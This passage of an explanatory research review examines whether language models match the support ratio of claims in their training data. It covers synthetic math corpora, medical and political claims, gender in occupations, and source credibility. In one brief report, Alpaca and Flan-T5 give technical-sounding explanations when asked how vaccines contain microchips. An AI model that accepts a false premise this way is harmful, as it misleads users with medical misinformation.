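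In one kind of corpus, the program made a random mistake in each wrong solution. In the other, it applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type. For example, the correct answer to 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15. A random mistake in the last step might give 2x + 11. A false rule that multiplies only the first term in the brackets turns 3 × (2x + 5) into 6x + 5, so the answer is always 2x + 5. Half of the solutions in each corpus were correct, so a model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability in both cases.

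Pair accuracy measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to a single wrong one. When several false answers split their share of the text, this is a misleading test of whether the model reproduces the ratio. If the correct answer has half of the text and five false answers have a tenth each, a model that matches these frequencies has a pair accuracy of 100%, although it gives half of its probability to false answers.

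The same thing happens even when the corpus contains only one wrong solution per problem. A model that has not memorised which random mistake goes with which problem must spread its probability over all the mistakes the program could have made. The main corpus had 12 possible mistakes per problem on average, so each would get only about 4%.

Krestnikov therefore had the program list every wrong solution it could produce for each problem, and calculated the aggregate share:

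aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all the false solutions).

In the example with five false answers, this is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. Splitting the false half into more answers does not change the result. If the corpus contains K wrong solutions for every correct one, frequency matching gives an aggregate share of 1/(K + 1), which is 50% for K = 1, 33.3% for K = 2 and 20% for K = 4.

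The distortion can be large. In one experiment, Krestnikov kept half of the solutions correct but varied the number of false rules, choosing one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, while the aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten, pair accuracy reached 90% and the aggregate share fell to 38.7%.

### A modest advantage over random errors

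The main experiment gave the following results.

| Parameters | Random errors, pair accuracy | Random errors, aggregate share | Consistent false rule, aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, nine percentage points more than the 50% that frequency matching predicts. This is roughly as if each correct solution counted as much as 1.4 wrong ones. Pair accuracy was 37 points above an even split, about four times the nine-point gap in probability. On a second corpus, where the correct and wrong solutions belonged to different problems, the aggregate share was almost the same, at 59.4%.

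The low shares in the smaller models do not mean that they preferred errors. Small models do not learn the calculations well enough to rule out mistakes, including ones they have never seen, and this lowers their aggregate share whatever they prefer. When Krestnikov trained models on a corpus with no false solutions, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 99.7% of the probability, but the smallest model gave it only 64.1%.

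When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. It fell below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to have a higher probability. When both solutions were the same length, the correct one reached 49.3% in the largest model.

One explanation for the difference is that a model has to memorise each random error separately, because it cannot work the error out from the problem, but it can learn a consistent false rule the same way it learns the correct one. Krestnikov tested this idea in larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters) on problems that were not in their training text. In one condition, the false answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus one of ten fixed amounts. A single digit in the problem determined which amount was added, so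 a model that learned the connection could predict the error.

| How the program chose the false answer | Aggregate share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| By a formula that the models never learned | 53.2% to 56.1% |
| By two or three digits in the problem | 47.6% to 49.2% |
| By one digit in the problem | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.3% to 50.7% |

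The easier it was to learn which error would appear, the less probability the models gave the correct answer. But the correct answer can still rank first with less than 50% of the probability. The 474-million-parameter model gave about 43% to the correct answer, about 24% to the false answer indicated by the digit, and the remaining third to other errors. It had only partly learned the connection between the digit and the false answer, and greedy decoding would probably still have returned the correct answer in most cases.

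The low share may mean that the model shifted towards the false system, or only that it was less certain of the correct product. Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities and so could not tell which had happened. The corpora for the different conditions also contained different problems, and some may have been easier to learn from.

### When most of the solutions are wrong

Krestnikov also varied the number of random errors per problem in the 86-million-parameter model. The third column below gives the result as a weight, w. If each correct solution counted as much as w wrong ones, the aggregate share would be w/(w + K).

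| Wrong solutions per correct one (K) | Aggregate share (frequency matching) | Weight of one correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% (50.0%) | 1.3 |
| 2 | 44.9% (33.3%) | 1.6 |
| 4 | 36.1% (20.0%) | 2.3 |

With four wrong solutions for every correct one, the model still gave the correct solution well over a third of the probability, when only a fifth of the text supported it. The weight appears to grow with the number of errors, but part of this comes from differences in length. Among problems whose possible solutions all have the same length, the weights are 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8. Krestnikov ran each setting only twice, and concludes only that the advantage does not shrink as errors become more common. (The share for one error is below the 59.0% in the main experiment because this test covered a wider set of problems.)

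The result was very different when the false solutions followed a consistent rule. Krestnikov raised the proportion of false solutions from 50% to 80%, using the smallest model and the corpus in which correct and wrong solutions belong to different problems.

| False solutions in the corpus | Pairs in which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
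| 80% | 90% |

Each problem here has only one false answer, so splitting cannot distort the comparison. The model followed the more common system and showed no visible preference for the correct one. The right-hand column gives counts of pairs, not probabilities, so it does not show that the model gave false solutions a probability of 0.72 when 60% of the text was false.

A model that matched frequencies perfectly would give the false solution a probability of 0.6 for every problem in that corpus. The false solution would then be the more probable one in 100% of pairs, just as it would be if the model gave it 0.99. A count of 72% means that the false solution was more probable for some problems and the correct one for others, but it does not show by how much. The false solution could have had a probability of 0.51 in 72 pairs out of 100 and 0.49 in the rest, or 0.99 in those 72 and 0.01 in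 the rest. Both hypotheses predict the direction of the sweep, and only the probabilities could have distinguished between them.

With random errors, pair accuracy was still 60% when 90% of the solutions were wrong. However, a model with no bias toward correct answers could have scored as high, because the wrong solutions took many forms.

### What Krestnikov withdrew

An earlier version of the paper made the stronger argument that training favours whichever set of answers the model can compress into the shortest description, so a more complicated false rule should lose more probability to the correct one. The main evidence was the experiment with several false rules, and Krestnikov withdrew the argument after calculating the aggregate share.

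A second experiment made a single false rule more complex by raising the number of constants a model had to store to apply it from 1 to 64. The correct solution's share against the one false solution in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all the false solutions the rule could have produced fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. Models that had not learned the constants again spread their probability over several wrong answers. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that consistent errors do worse than chance would predict and that models of every size favour correct answers over random errors.

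This experiment produced an unexplained exception. In the version with one constant, the false rule was consistent, gave a single false answer per problem, and led to solutions of nearly the same length as the correct ones, yet the correct solution had an advantage in models of every size. This may be because the false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Consistency alone does not guarantee that a false system will do as well as the correct one.

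The advantage over random errors may also depend on the network's design. On unseen problems, a 418-million-parameter model of the newer Qwen3 type gave the correct answer 56.8% of the time, while a GPT-2 type of almost the same size did so 51.2% of the time. All of these models are much smaller than commercial systems, and Krestnikov makes no claims about those.

Extending the result to ordinary facts is harder still. Krestnikov altered 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by swapping names, either at random or consistently (every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo"). After training on an equal mix of original and consistently altered paragraphs, models of all sizes preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs, so here too they did not favor true statements over consistent false ones. The random swaps produced no usable measurement. Even a simplified test with one name per paragraph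 had about 2,800 possible wrong names, and a model trained only on unaltered text gave the right name less than 6% of the total probability.

If correct mathematics has an advantage because it is predictable, arbitrary facts such as birthdays should have no advantage. A town's true location might have one, because it fits with distances, road numbers and the names of neighbouring towns, but Krestnikov did not test such facts.

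### Why many possible answers are harder to match

A model may also fail to match frequencies because there are too many possible continuations. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) compares contexts that occur equally often but differ in how many tokens can follow them. It measures ambiguity as the exponential of the entropy, which gives an effective number of continuations. Ten equally likely tokens count as 10, and a 70/30 split between two tokens counts as 1.84.

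Researchers calculated how often each word follows each pair of words in a collection of children's stories, generated new text from these frequencies, and trained a small transformer on it. Because they knew the true frequencies, they could measure the model's error for every pair. Among equally common pairs, the error was larger for those with more possible next words. The model consistently gave too much probability to words that never followed the pair.

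Zucchet and colleagues trace this to several causes, which they derive for a simplified network with k equally likely continuations:

- Storing the distribution takes about k times as much capacity as storing a single continuation.
- The list of numbers that represents the context just before the output must have at least 2k entries.
- Early in training, the model learns at a rate proportional to 1/k, because each continuation appears less often.
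- Each training example shows only one of the continuations, so the model's probabilities keep fluctuating. The resulting error is zero for k = 1 and grows with k towards a fixed limit.

For a dispute between two dates, most of these difficulties are small. Two answers need about twice the capacity of one, and GPT-2 XL represents each context with 1,600 numbers, far more than the four it would need. The fluctuations matter more, because the error with two continuations is already half of its limit. For a context with hundreds of continuations, all of the difficulties are large, which fits Izzo's finding that the Pythia models matched their corpus worst where the next token varied most.

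More parameters and longer training improved the fit about equally for all contexts. Representing each context with a longer list of numbers helped mainly with the ambiguous ones, as did training on the full set of true frequencies instead of one sampled word at a time. Developers cannot train on true frequencies with ordinary text, because they do not know them.

For the same reason, Zucchet and colleagues could test a real language model only indirectly. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 as a stand-in for the true distribution and measured how far the 1-billion-parameter version differed from it. Among contexts that were about equally common, the difference was again larger for the more ambiguous ones. Because the larger model also makes errors, this result shows where the two models disagree and only suggests how far either is from the frequencies in the text.

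## Do answers follow the balance of support and contradiction in real training corpora?

Researchers know the support ratio exactly when they write the training text themselves, but they have to estimate it for a real corpus. Counts of words that appear together include text that denies a claim, so a person or a separate model has to read the documents. Two research groups have done this for models whose training text is at least roughly known, one with medical claims and the other with political positions.

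### Twelve disputed medical claims

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched three training corpora for 12 medical claims that are false or lack good evidence, such as that magnets relieve arthritis. The corpora were Dolma, used to train OLMo; C4, used to train Google's Flan-T5; and RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the text used to train Meta's first LLaMA models, on which Alpaca was built.

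Jia and colleagues searched for documents using a pair of keywords for each claim. To exclude unrelated mentions, they kept only documents in which the keywords were within 200 characters of each other, up to 100 documents per claim. GPT-4o then labelled each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unclear. The researchers calculated the support ratio, R, from the supporting and contradicting documents. The unclear ones were mostly low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms.

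Jia and colleagues estimated the number of supporting documents in the whole corpus by multiplying three numbers: the number of documents that contain both keywords, the share of examined documents in which the keywords are close together, and the share of labelled documents that support the claim.

Suppose GPT-4o classifies 25 documents as supporting, 55 as contradicting and 20 as unclear. The support ratio is 25/80, or 31%. If 400,000 documents contain both keywords, and the keywords are close together in 46% of those examined, the estimated number of supporting documents is 0.25 × 0.46 × 400,000 = 46,000.

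| Keywords | Ratio in Dolma | Ratio in C4 | Ratio in RedPajama | Supporting documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% | 330 |
| Fluoride, cancer | 61% | 75% | 56% | 5,000 |
| Gerson (a diet therapy), cancer | 52% | 50% | 57% | 7,200 |
| Antiperspirant, breast cancer | 43% | 54% | 47% | 1,800 |
| Vaccines, autism | 31% | 44% | 25% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin, COVID | 30% | – | 35% | 27,000 |
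| Masks, oxygenation | 29% | 0% | 33% | 390 |
| Chelation (metal removal), autism | 23% | 44% | 24% | 990 |
| Chelation, cancer | 20% | 19% | 0% | 780 |
| 5G, COVID | 13% | – | 4% | 7,000 |
| MMS (a bleach solution), autism | 6% | 58% | 5% | 120 |
| Vaccines, microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% | 330 |

C4 has no figures for two claims because it predates COVID. The other ratios are approximate. With 100 labelled documents, a ratio near 60% has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, and the margin is wider when many documents are unclear. Some C4 figures come from very little text. The 58% for MMS and autism, for example, corresponds to an estimated eight supporting documents.

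Training corpora also contain some text that contradicts well-established claims. In Dolma, 17% of the relevant documents contradicted the statement that the MMR vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles, mostly with personal anecdotes.

### The share of documents and the number

Jia and colleagues asked four post-trained models about each claim: OLMo, Alpaca, Flan-T5 and Llama 3.1 (whose training text is secret). One of the researchers labelled each answer as denying, neutral or supportive.

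None of the three models with known corpora denied either that fluoride in drinking water raises the risk of cancer or that magnets help with arthritis. These two claims have the highest support ratios in Dolma and C4. In RedPajama, the claim about Gerson therapy has a higher ratio than either, but by less than the margin of error.

The claim that vaccines cause autism shows why the ratio of supporting to contradicting documents might matter more than the number of supporting ones. Dolma contains about 46,000 documents that support the claim, roughly 140 times as many as support magnet therapy. But these make up only 31% of the supporting and contradicting documents combined, which implies that about 102,000 contradict it. Only about 170 contradict the claim about magnet therapy. If models' answers depended only on the number of supporting documents, they should endorse the autism claim far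 more readily than the magnet claim. The training loss doesn't favor this, because the probability that minimizes it depends only on the proportions.

The answers fit the support ratio slightly better than the number of supporting documents. Jia and colleagues scored each denial 0, each neutral answer 1 and each supportive answer 2, then summed the scores for each claim. The rank correlation of these totals was 0.28 with the support ratio and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. With 12 claims, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Jia and colleagues call neither correlation strong.

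They also split the claims in half by ratio. OLMo's average score rose from 0.33 in the lower half to 0.67 in the upper half, and Alpaca's rose from 0.5 to 1.5. When they split the claims by number of documents instead, OLMo's score did not change and Alpaca's fell from 1.33 to 0.67. Each half has only six claims, so OLMo's increase is two points in total, which is the effect of one answer changing from denial to support. The claims about fluoride and magnets, both in the upper half, could account for much of the difference.

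### Questions that take the claim for granted

The wording of the question had a clearer effect than the support ratio. Jia and colleagues asked about every claim with both a direct question ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and a presupposing question that took the claim for granted (such as "How does X cause Y?").

| Type of question | Denied the claim | Neutral | Supported the claim |
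|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 85% | 4% | 10% |
| Presupposing | 54% | 13% | 31% |

The four models each answered both types of question about 12 claims, giving 48 answers per type. About 5 answers to direct questions were supportive, compared with about 15 answers to presupposing questions. The increase was smaller for models with extra medical training, from 17% of answers to 27%.

An answer can depart far from the overall balance of support and contradiction in a corpus. Only 10% of the relevant documents in RedPajama and 4% of those in C4 support the claim that vaccines contain microchips, and all four models denied it when asked for evidence. But when asked "How do vaccines contain microchips?", Alpaca and Flan-T5 gave technical-sounding explanations.

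Frequency matching within genres, described earlier, could still produce this result. People who ask how vaccines contain microchips mostly believe they do, while a page that asks whether there is any evidence that they do is often a fact-check. Alternatively, post-training may have taught the models to go along with a user's premise. Jia and colleagues did not sort the documents by how they frame the claim, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

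The overall averages also do not show whether models match the balance of the corpus or follow its majority. The mean support ratio of the 12 claims in Dolma is about 31%, so a model that matched the corpus would support the claims in about 31% of sampled answers. A model that followed the majority would support only the three claims with ratios above 50%, so 25% of its answers would be supportive. Supportive answers made up 31% of replies to presupposing questions, but the match with the first prediction is probably a coincidence, since direct questions gave 10%. The difference between the two predictions is much smaller than the effect of the question's wording.

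### Eight policy issues

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025; updated 2026) used random sampling instead of a keyword search to draw between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of four pretraining corpora. Two of the corpora were used for OLMo 3, and the others were RefinedWeb (used for Falcon2) and the Pile (used for Pythia). About 5% of the documents leaned politically left or right. GPT-5.4 mini then labelled the documents' positions on eight policy issues.

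Ceron and colleagues summarised each issue with a stance score,

S = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing),

which runs from −1 to 1. It contains the same information as the support ratio, since S = 2R − 1. A score of 0.5, for example, means that 75% of the documents with a position support the policy. Their counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile give these support ratios:

| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
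|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 79% | 77% |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | 76% | 75% |
| More social welfare | 68% | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | 61% | 59% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 46% | 46% |
| Law and order | 43% | 42% |
| Restrictive financial policy (such as budget cuts) | 29% | 27% |
| Liberal economic policy (such as deregulation) | 26% | 27% |

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' positions using 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. For example, agreeing that childcare should be free for at least three days a week counts as support for more social welfare. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negation and a reversal, combined each wording with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination at temperature 1. They averaged the resulting 2,160 answers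 per statement into a score from −1 to 1 for each policy.

The models' scores correlated strongly with those of their training text. The correlation was 0.92 between the OLMo 3 base model and its main corpus, and 0.88 between Falcon2 and RefinedWeb. The average over seven model-dataset pairs was also 0.88, though five of those pairs involve stages of OLMo 3.

The correlation between the positions in Pythia's answers and those in the Pile was only 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be zero. Many of Pythia's answers were invalid, and on four of the eight issues its answers showed no statistically significant position. The Pile has clear majorities on most issues, so the weak result probably reflects Pythia's limited ability to answer the questionnaire.

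### A high correlation without matching

The correlations leave a lot of uncertainty about how closely models reproduce the balance of their training text, because each is calculated from only eight points, one per policy. Falcon2's correlation of 0.88, for example, has a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98.

The eight policies are not independent, either. In both corpora in the table, a majority supports each of the four left-leaning policies and opposes each of the four right-leaning ones. Any model that generally leans left will therefore correlate with these corpora, even if it has learned nothing about the balance on each issue.

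Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect, only how closely the points fit a rising straight line, whatever its slope or height. The table below compares three imaginary models with RefinedWeb. The first matches the ratios, the second moves only a tenth of the way from 50% towards each ratio, and the third always gives the answer that most of the text supports.

| Imaginary model | Agrees with more environmental protection (79% in the corpus) | Agrees with liberal economic policy (26% in the corpus) | Correlation over all eight policies |
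|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching | 79% | 26% | 1.00 |
| Hedging | 53% | 48% | 1.00 |
| Majority following | 100% | 0% | 0.91 |

The correlation can be the same whether a model matches the balance of its training text exactly or barely takes sides. Even a model that always sided completely with the majority would have a correlation of 0.91, which is higher than Falcon2's actual figure. So the results of Ceron and colleagues show that models tend to favour the policies their training text favours, but not whether they do so in the same proportions. In a real model, OLMo 3, later training made positions stronger on most issues without changing their direction, yet the correlation with the training data stayed between 0.91 and 0.96.

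### Corpora that resemble one another

The four pretraining corpora have nearly the same political balance. Their average pairwise correlation is 0.96, and the correlation between RefinedWeb and the Pile is 0.997. Falcon2 must therefore correlate almost exactly as strongly with the Pile, which it was not trained on, as with RefinedWeb.

Ceron and colleagues chose models whose training text does not overlap, so a shared dataset cannot explain why the models lean the same way. But the models may still have learned their positions from something else they have in common, rather than each from its own corpus. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as associations and do not claim that changing the text would change the answers in proportion.

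Jia and colleagues had the same problem in another part of their study, on medical abbreviations. They counted how often each abbreviation appears with its meaning and compared the counts with how often models could expand it. Alpaca's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the counts from RedPajama, the corpus closest to its training text, but 0.64 with the counts from C4 and from Dolma. Part of the reason may be that the RedPajama counts were rougher, because Jia and colleagues lost access to that corpus during the study and had to base part of the estimate on the other two.

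Because of the similarity between corpora, a public corpus can stand in for training text that a company keeps secret. He et al., for instance, also tested counts from Dolma on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. But the similarity also means that a correlation between a model's answers and its corpus is weak evidence about the effect of that particular corpus. Better evidence would come from training two models of the same design on separate corpora that differ sharply on some claims.

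### Separating the text from the world it describes

Training text and model answers might also agree because both reflect public opinion. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2025) tested this using a survey about 32 cases before the US Supreme Court, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and gun control. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people had said whether they agreed with each decision.

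Xu and colleagues searched five corpora for documents about each case, using keywords and the names of the parties. They had Llama 3 70B score each document from 1 (strongly against the decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), then converted each case's average score into a probability of support. They also sampled 30 answers per case from each of eight models at temperature 1.

Answers from two post-trained versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.63 and 0.57. Both correlations were significantly stronger than those with the views of the public as a whole, the views of Democrats or Republicans, or the justices' own votes. This counts against the idea that OLMo's answers match its corpus only because both match public opinion. A result based on 32 cases depends less on a few data points than one based on eight policies, but a correlation of 0.63 still has a confidence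 interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.80.

Other models gave less clear results. Llama 3 70B correlated with RedPajama at 0.53 and with Democratic respondents at 0.48, not a significant difference. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant correlation with the corpora closest to its own training text, perhaps because those corpora do not capture what it learned in other languages. GPT-4o correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma, RedPajama and a third web corpus than with any of the human groups, but OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training text. As in the political study, these three corpora closely resemble one another.

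The measurements have two weaknesses. Llama 3 70B labelled the documents and was also one of the models tested, so any bias in its labels might make its own answers look closer to the corpora. Its labels had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human reader's, which is good but leaves room for such a bias. Also, sets of documents with different support ratios can have the same average score. If 100 documents all score 4, the average is 4 and all of them support the decision. If 75 score 5 and 25 score 1, the average is still 4, but only 75% support it.

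Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, studied fame instead of opinion. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3. They then had two post-trained OLMo models pick the more popular name in each of many pairs, and turned these choices into a ranking. They used Wikipedia page views to measure real popularity. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the number of mentions in the training text.

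| | All 2,000 names | 1,000 most mentioned | 1,000 least mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Choices of the 7-billion-parameter model | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Choices of the 32-billion-parameter model | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The figures in the first column are high partly because Mozafari and colleagues left out names in the middle of the range. From a larger random sample, they took only the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned names of each type. Telling a famous city from an obscure village is easy, and the correlations within each group are much lower.

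Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than real popularity. But the table only compares mentions with judgments and mentions with page views, and supporting that conclusion would also require comparing judgments with page views. The result for rarely mentioned names is more informative. For these names, page views hardly follow the number of mentions, while the models' choices follow it to some extent, as they should if the models learned about the names from the text.

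This study can't test frequency matching, because a name that appears often does not contradict one that appears rarely. A ranking also shows only which name comes first, not whether the model's preference is proportional to the counts.

### A plot that would test matching

A direct test would plot one point for each disputed claim, with its support ratio in the training text on the horizontal axis and the share of sampled answers that support it on the vertical axis. If the model matches frequencies, the points lie on the diagonal, so a claim with a support ratio of 30% gets 30% of the answers. If the model follows the majority and each claim has only one rival, the points lie near the bottom for ratios below 50% and near the top for ratios above 50%. If the model hedges, the points rise less steeply than the diagonal.

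A curve with two adjustable numbers covers all of these cases. If R is the support ratio and p is the share of supportive answers, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b ln(R/(1 − R)).

Frequency matching means a = 0 and b = 1. If b is greater than 1, the model exaggerates majorities, and if b is between 0 and 1, it understates them. The value of a shifts every answer towards support or denial. If each supporting document counts as much as w contradicting ones, a is ln w and b is still 1.

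A temperature below 1 also raises b, so the experimenter has to sample the answers at temperature 1.

Errors in the labels could distort the result. If the labelling model confuses support with contradiction in one document out of five, a true ratio of 90% appears as 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A language model that matched the true ratio would then seem to exaggerate the majority. Random error from small samples has the opposite effect, because it scatters the points horizontally and flattens the fitted line. With only 100 labelled documents per claim, a model that hedges could be hard to tell from one that matches the ratio.

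Neither Jia and colleagues nor Ceron and colleagues drew this plot. Jia and colleagues had only one answer per question, which is too few to estimate a share. Ceron and colleagues had thousands of answers sampled at temperature 1, and both of their stance scores can be converted into shares, so their data would allow it. But the plot would have only eight points for each model, and in RefinedWeb and the Pile none has a ratio above 80% or below 25%. The two axes also would not measure quite the same thing, because the models answered questions written for European voters, while the documents came from English-language text on much broader topics.

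### Women in 220 occupations

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) drew a similar plot for gender. They took up to 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted male and female words in the sentences that mention the occupation. Then they had OLMo continue neutral and mildly positive or negative openings, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and counted the continuations that used only male or only female words. Each point on the plot shows one occupation's female share in Dolma on one axis and in OLMo's text on the other.

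The female share for each occupation in the base model's text correlated strongly with the share in Dolma. Women were the minority in Dolma for 192 of the 220 occupations, and for most of these their share was even lower in OLMo's text. On average, an occupation's female share was 25 percentage points away from an even split in Dolma and 35 points away in OLMo's text. For an occupation where women are the minority, this is like the female share falling from 25% to 15%. Changing the wording or the sampling settings made little difference.

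This kind of average cannot show whether the model exaggerates majorities or shifts everything towards men. In the formula above, the change from 25% to 15% fits either b = 1.6 with no shift, or b = 1 with each female mention counting about half as much as a male one. Mostly female occupations can separate the two explanations, because exaggeration would raise the female share and a shift towards men would lower it. In personal care, where Dolma contains more mentions of women than men, the distance from an even split shrank from 8 points to 2. This favours a shift towards men over exaggeration, but it is only one sector and the differences are small.

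Part of the gap may come from how it was measured. Thaler and colleagues counted words in single sentences for Dolma but classified whole passages for OLMo, and discarded passages that mentioned both men and women. Text about gender also doesn't necessarily involve a disputed claim, since one nurse can be a man and another a woman without contradiction.

After post-training, OLMo's text no longer followed these shares closely, and one version mentioned women more often than men in most occupations. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) reports a similar shift in OLMo 3. The balance of men and women in that model's first set of post-training examples does not explain the shift.

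## Do some sources and styles count for more than others?

The support ratio counts every document equally, whether it is a newspaper report or a badly spelled post, but some documents may affect a language model's answers more than others. Suppose two rival claims appear equally often, but one appears in text that looks more trustworthy. Frequency matching predicts that the model will give each claim equally often, so if it gives the claim from the more trustworthy-looking text more often, there must be another explanation.

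### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

Li, Cao and colleagues invented 1,000 people for *Formality is Favored* and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. Each person had two biographies that disagreed on all five facts. Five texts presented one biography in one style, and five presented the other in a different style, so the support ratio was 0.5. A newspaper-style text might begin "Born on May 29, 2012 in Nanjing, China", and a novel-style one "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803".

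The researchers trained LLaMA 2, a 7-billion-parameter model that is now several generations old, on these texts for five passes. They then wrote each pair of rival facts as two short, plain sentences, identical except for the conflicting detail, and recorded which one the model assigned a higher probability.

| Style of the first version, and of its rival | First version more probable, all facts | First version more probable, birth dates |
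|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, novel | 63.9% | 80.1% |
| Scientific report, novel | 61.8% | 75.5% |
| Newspaper, social media | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| Good spelling, poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% |
| Scientific report, social media | 59.1% | 76.0% |
| Newspaper, scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% |
| Social media, novel | 50.2% | 52.9% |

The two formal styles beat the two informal ones, but there was no winner within either pair. Birth dates account for much of the effect. Without them, newspapers beat novels in 59.9% of comparisons, and good spelling beats poor spelling in 55.7%. Like pair accuracy, these figures are shares of comparisons, not probabilities that the model gave to either version.

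A model that matches frequencies within each genre could also produce this result, if the plain test sentences read more like news than like fiction. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with sentences in the style of a novel, and newspapers still beat novels in 64.8% of comparisons. The figure changed a great deal for individual facts, falling from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rising from 63.7% to 83.5% for degree subjects. Wording clearly mattered, but it did not consistently help the version from novels.

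Other models showed the same preference to different degrees. Newspapers beat social media in 77.3% of comparisons in the largest Pythia model tested, and in 57.2% and 60.1% of comparisons in two Chinese models trained on translated biographies. Larger Pythia models showed a stronger preference.

### A source's record

Li and colleagues propose that a model learns which features of a text predict that other documents in the training data will agree with it. Other documents often repeat the facts in a newspaper report but seldom those in a novel. A model that has learned this pattern would give more weight to a new claim written in newspaper style, even if no other document mentions the claim.

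They tested the idea with two groups of invented newspapers, A and B, so the model had no prior associations with their names. For some of the fictional people, the training text contained one biography attributed to a newspaper in group A, a conflicting one attributed to a newspaper in group B, and others with no source. In one version of the experiment, nine of every ten unattributed biographies agreed with the one from group A. The remaining people had only one biography from each group.

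For these remaining people, the model favoured A's version, and this preference was stronger the more often A had agreed with the majority elsewhere. When the unattributed biographies were evenly split, the model favoured neither version. It could also learn to distinguish sources by a number. When issues of an invented "Global News" below volume 1,000 agreed with the majority and later issues did not, the model came to favour the early issues.

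Frequency still matters here, but indirectly. The support ratio for each of the remaining people is 0.5, so counting documents about that person gives no reason to favour A. But for the other people, a sentence without a source gives A's version nine times out of ten. If the model applies this regularity to a new person, it should expect an unattributed sentence to give A's version with a probability of about 0.9. It would then be matching the frequencies in the source's record instead of those for the claim itself. (The published scores again count comparisons, so they do not show whether the probability came close to 0.9.)

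A source earns a good record of this kind by agreeing with other documents, so if most of them repeat a misconception, a source that repeats it too will gain weight. Krestnikov's mathematical experiments, where a consistent false rule did as well as the correct one, suggest that training offers little protection against this.

The preference for newspapers was also easy to change. It disappeared when Li and colleagues added biographies in a neutral style that supported the newspaper and novel versions equally often. When the added biographies supported the novels nine times out of ten, the model came to favour novels.

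*Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) had found much the same in GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on text about 60 fictitious chatbots, in which two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included unsourced descriptions that matched one publication or the other. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 did.

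| Unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers about the other chatbots that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

At 75%, the model followed TechNews more often than the publication's record justified. It may have been following the majority, or greedy decoding may simply have exaggerated a probability near 0.75.

### Learning which statements to use

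In both of these experiments, the model saw the evidence about a source and the source's new claims in the same training run. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) separated the two to see whether a source's record changes how a model later learns from that source.

Researchers gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and finetuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers that used only the aliases. The training text also contained definitions linking aliases to names, each beginning with one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, so if one linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the second tag always linked the alias to a person whom the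 answers did not fit.

In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions that could show which definitions were right. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The effect was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned something about how to learn, though the training wasn't designed to teach it that.

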